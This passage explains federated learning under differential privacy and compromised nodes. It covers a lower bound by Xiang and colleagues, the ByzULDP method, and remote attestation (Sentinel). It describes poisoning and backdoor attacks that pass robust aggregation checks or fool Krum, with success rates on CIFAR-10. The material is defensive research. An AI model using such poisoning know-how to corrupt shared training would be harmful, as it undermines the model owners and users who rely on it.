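Secure aggregation does not protect the published model, which may reveal something about the data. Differential privacy limits this leakage by adding random noise, so that any result the server might publish is almost equally likely under two datasets that differ only in one person's or one node's data. Its probability under one dataset can be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small number δ. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

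Item-level privacy protects a single record, such as one picture, while user-level privacy protects everything a node holds. A home camera needs user-level privacy, because hiding one picture of a resident does little good if a thousand others remain exposed.

If the nodes do not trust the server with their data, each has to add noise to its update before sending it, which increases the variance of the honest updates. Suppose a model has a million weights, the honest variance is 0.25, and each node adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. The noise adds 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100 to the variance. For a rule with κ = 4/9, the limit on the squared error rises from 0.11 to about 45. In a plain average over 13 honest nodes, the same noise would add only about 8 to the squared error.

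Compromised nodes can hide in this wider spread. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) presents false updates that follow the privacy protocol and pass a robust rule's checks. Across three protocols and three datasets, the attacks either destabilised training or substantially lowered accuracy.

If the nodes trust the server, the server can apply the rule to the original updates and add noise only to the output. The amount of noise depends on the rule's sensitivity, which is the most the output can change when one honest node's data changes. Suppose 51 nodes send −1 and 50 send 1. If one node switches from −1 to 1, the average moves by only 0.02, but the median jumps from −1 to 1. The median therefore needs about 100 times as much noise as the average to hide one node's data.

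The trimmed mean needs much less noise. With 1,000 nodes, 250 of them compromised, it averages the middle 500 values, so one honest value has at most twice the influence it would have in an ordinary mean. A rule that withstands attacks well may therefore be a poor choice when privacy matters.

### A lower bound with privacy and compromised nodes

Xiang and colleagues published a lower bound for this setting in November 2026. The server is trusted, the method gives user-level privacy, and up to f of n nodes are compromised, with f below n/2. For any such method, there are honest losses on which the squared gradient at the final model is, on average, at least a constant times

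(f/n)G² + (1 + f/n) × dG² ln(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²).

- The first term is the cost of compromised nodes, which is there even without privacy.
- The second term is the cost of privacy. It grows with the number of weights, d, because each weight needs noise.
- Halving ε multiplies the second term by four.
- Doubling the numbers of honest and compromised nodes divides the second term by four, because each node is easier to hide in a larger group.

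The table gives both terms, without the constant, for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. A quarter of the nodes are compromised.

| Nodes | Weights | Cost of compromised nodes | Cost of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.25G² | 0.01G² |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.25G² | 0.10G² |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.25G² | 1.0G² |

Privacy therefore hurts small networks the most. Collecting more data at each node does not reduce the bound, because in the worst case all of a node's readings are identical.

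The factor 1 + f/n represents the extra penalty for requiring robustness and privacy together. It lies between 1 and 1.5, so the unspecified constant could absorb it. The theorem therefore shows that robustness and privacy each carry a penalty, but not that the penalty for combining them is much larger than the sum of the two.

Without a trusted server, the known guarantees are much worse. Xiang and colleagues compare their method, ByzULDP, with CAFCOR, in which the nodes add coordinated noise themselves. With 250 of 1,000 nodes compromised, and leaving out constants, combining privacy with robustness adds up to a quarter of the ordinary privacy error in ByzULDP's guarantee and up to 250 times that error in CAFCOR's. These are upper limits, so the real difference may be smaller.

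ByzULDP combines local momentum with the trimmed mean. Before applying the trimmed mean, the server mixes each node's vector with the previous round's noisy output. If that output makes up 90% of the mixture, each node has a tenth of the influence on the new output that it would have without mixing, so the server can add a tenth as much noise.

The researchers prove that the error left after long training is close to the lower bound when the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount). But the proof also assumes that gradients never exceed a fixed length, whatever the model. No loss satisfies both conditions everywhere, since a strongly convex loss becomes steeper without limit far from its minimum, so the result can apply only if training stays within a limited region. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially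 Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, criticise the same assumption in earlier work and prove a guarantee without it for nodes that add their own noise.

Xiang and colleagues tested ByzULDP on pictures of digits and clothing, with 1,000 nodes that each held two of the ten classes. With privacy noise, the trimmed mean was more accurate under attack than the other robust methods. Of the other rules within ByzULDP, only centred clipping reached a useful accuracy. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median did not, which fits their high sensitivity.

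### Checking the program instead of the update

Remote attestation could let the server accept unusual updates without guessing whether they are honest. A protected part of the node's processor records how the training program runs and signs the record with a key that the rest of the device cannot read. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, built a system of this kind called Sentinel:

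1. The server sends each node the current model and a new random number, which prevents the node from reusing an old record.
2. The node trains the model while the protected recorder logs the path through the program and any changes to the data, weights, gradients and settings.
3. The recorder signs the log together with the update and the random number.
4. The server checks the signature and the log, and averages only the updates that pass.

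An honest warehouse camera would pass even if its gradient were unusual, because it ran the correct program. The table shows how often a backdoor attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 in a network of 100 nodes. The attackers diverted the training program to a malicious routine designed to fool Krum.

| Defence | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 25.9% | 38.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 35.7% | 44.0% |
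| Coordinate-wise median | 44.3% | 59.5% |
| Krum | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| FLTrust | 1.7% | 28.3% |
| Sentinel | 0% | 0% |

Every defence except Sentinel did worse when the nodes' data differed, and only FLTrust and Sentinel did better than plain averaging. Sentinel's perfect score is less surprising given that the attacks tampered with exactly what it monitors.

On a Raspberry Pi 5, attestation lengthened training by about 9% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server took at most about 6 milliseconds to check a record, so checking 100 nodes one after another would take at most about 0.6 seconds.

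In exchange, the server has to trust the hardware. Zhang, Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker works through software and cannot tamper with the recorder or steal its key. Someone who takes a sensor off a wall and extracts the key could sign any update. If the server relied on attestation instead of filtering, that one node could control the average.

Attestation also does not remove the error that privacy adds, since the second term of the lower bound remains even when no nodes are compromised. Attestation could make secure aggregation easier to use, because the server would no longer need to inspect each update, but Sentinel still sends the updates to the server in readable form.

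A correct program can also train on false data. Sentinel checks that the data do not change during training, which does not prove that they were true when the node recorded them. Images from a camera pointed at a printed photograph of an empty corridor would pass this check, as would readings from a thermometer above a cigarette lighter. Zhang, Jin and colleagues say that Sentinel does not directly defend against physical attacks, although unusual patterns in the log may reveal some of them.

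Peng and colleagues' result suggests that the server could simply average the attested updates if attackers can change only labels and the honest nodes' data differ widely. A model that predicts temperatures from raw readings would still need limits on those readings, and only a nearby sensor could show that a plausible reading was false.
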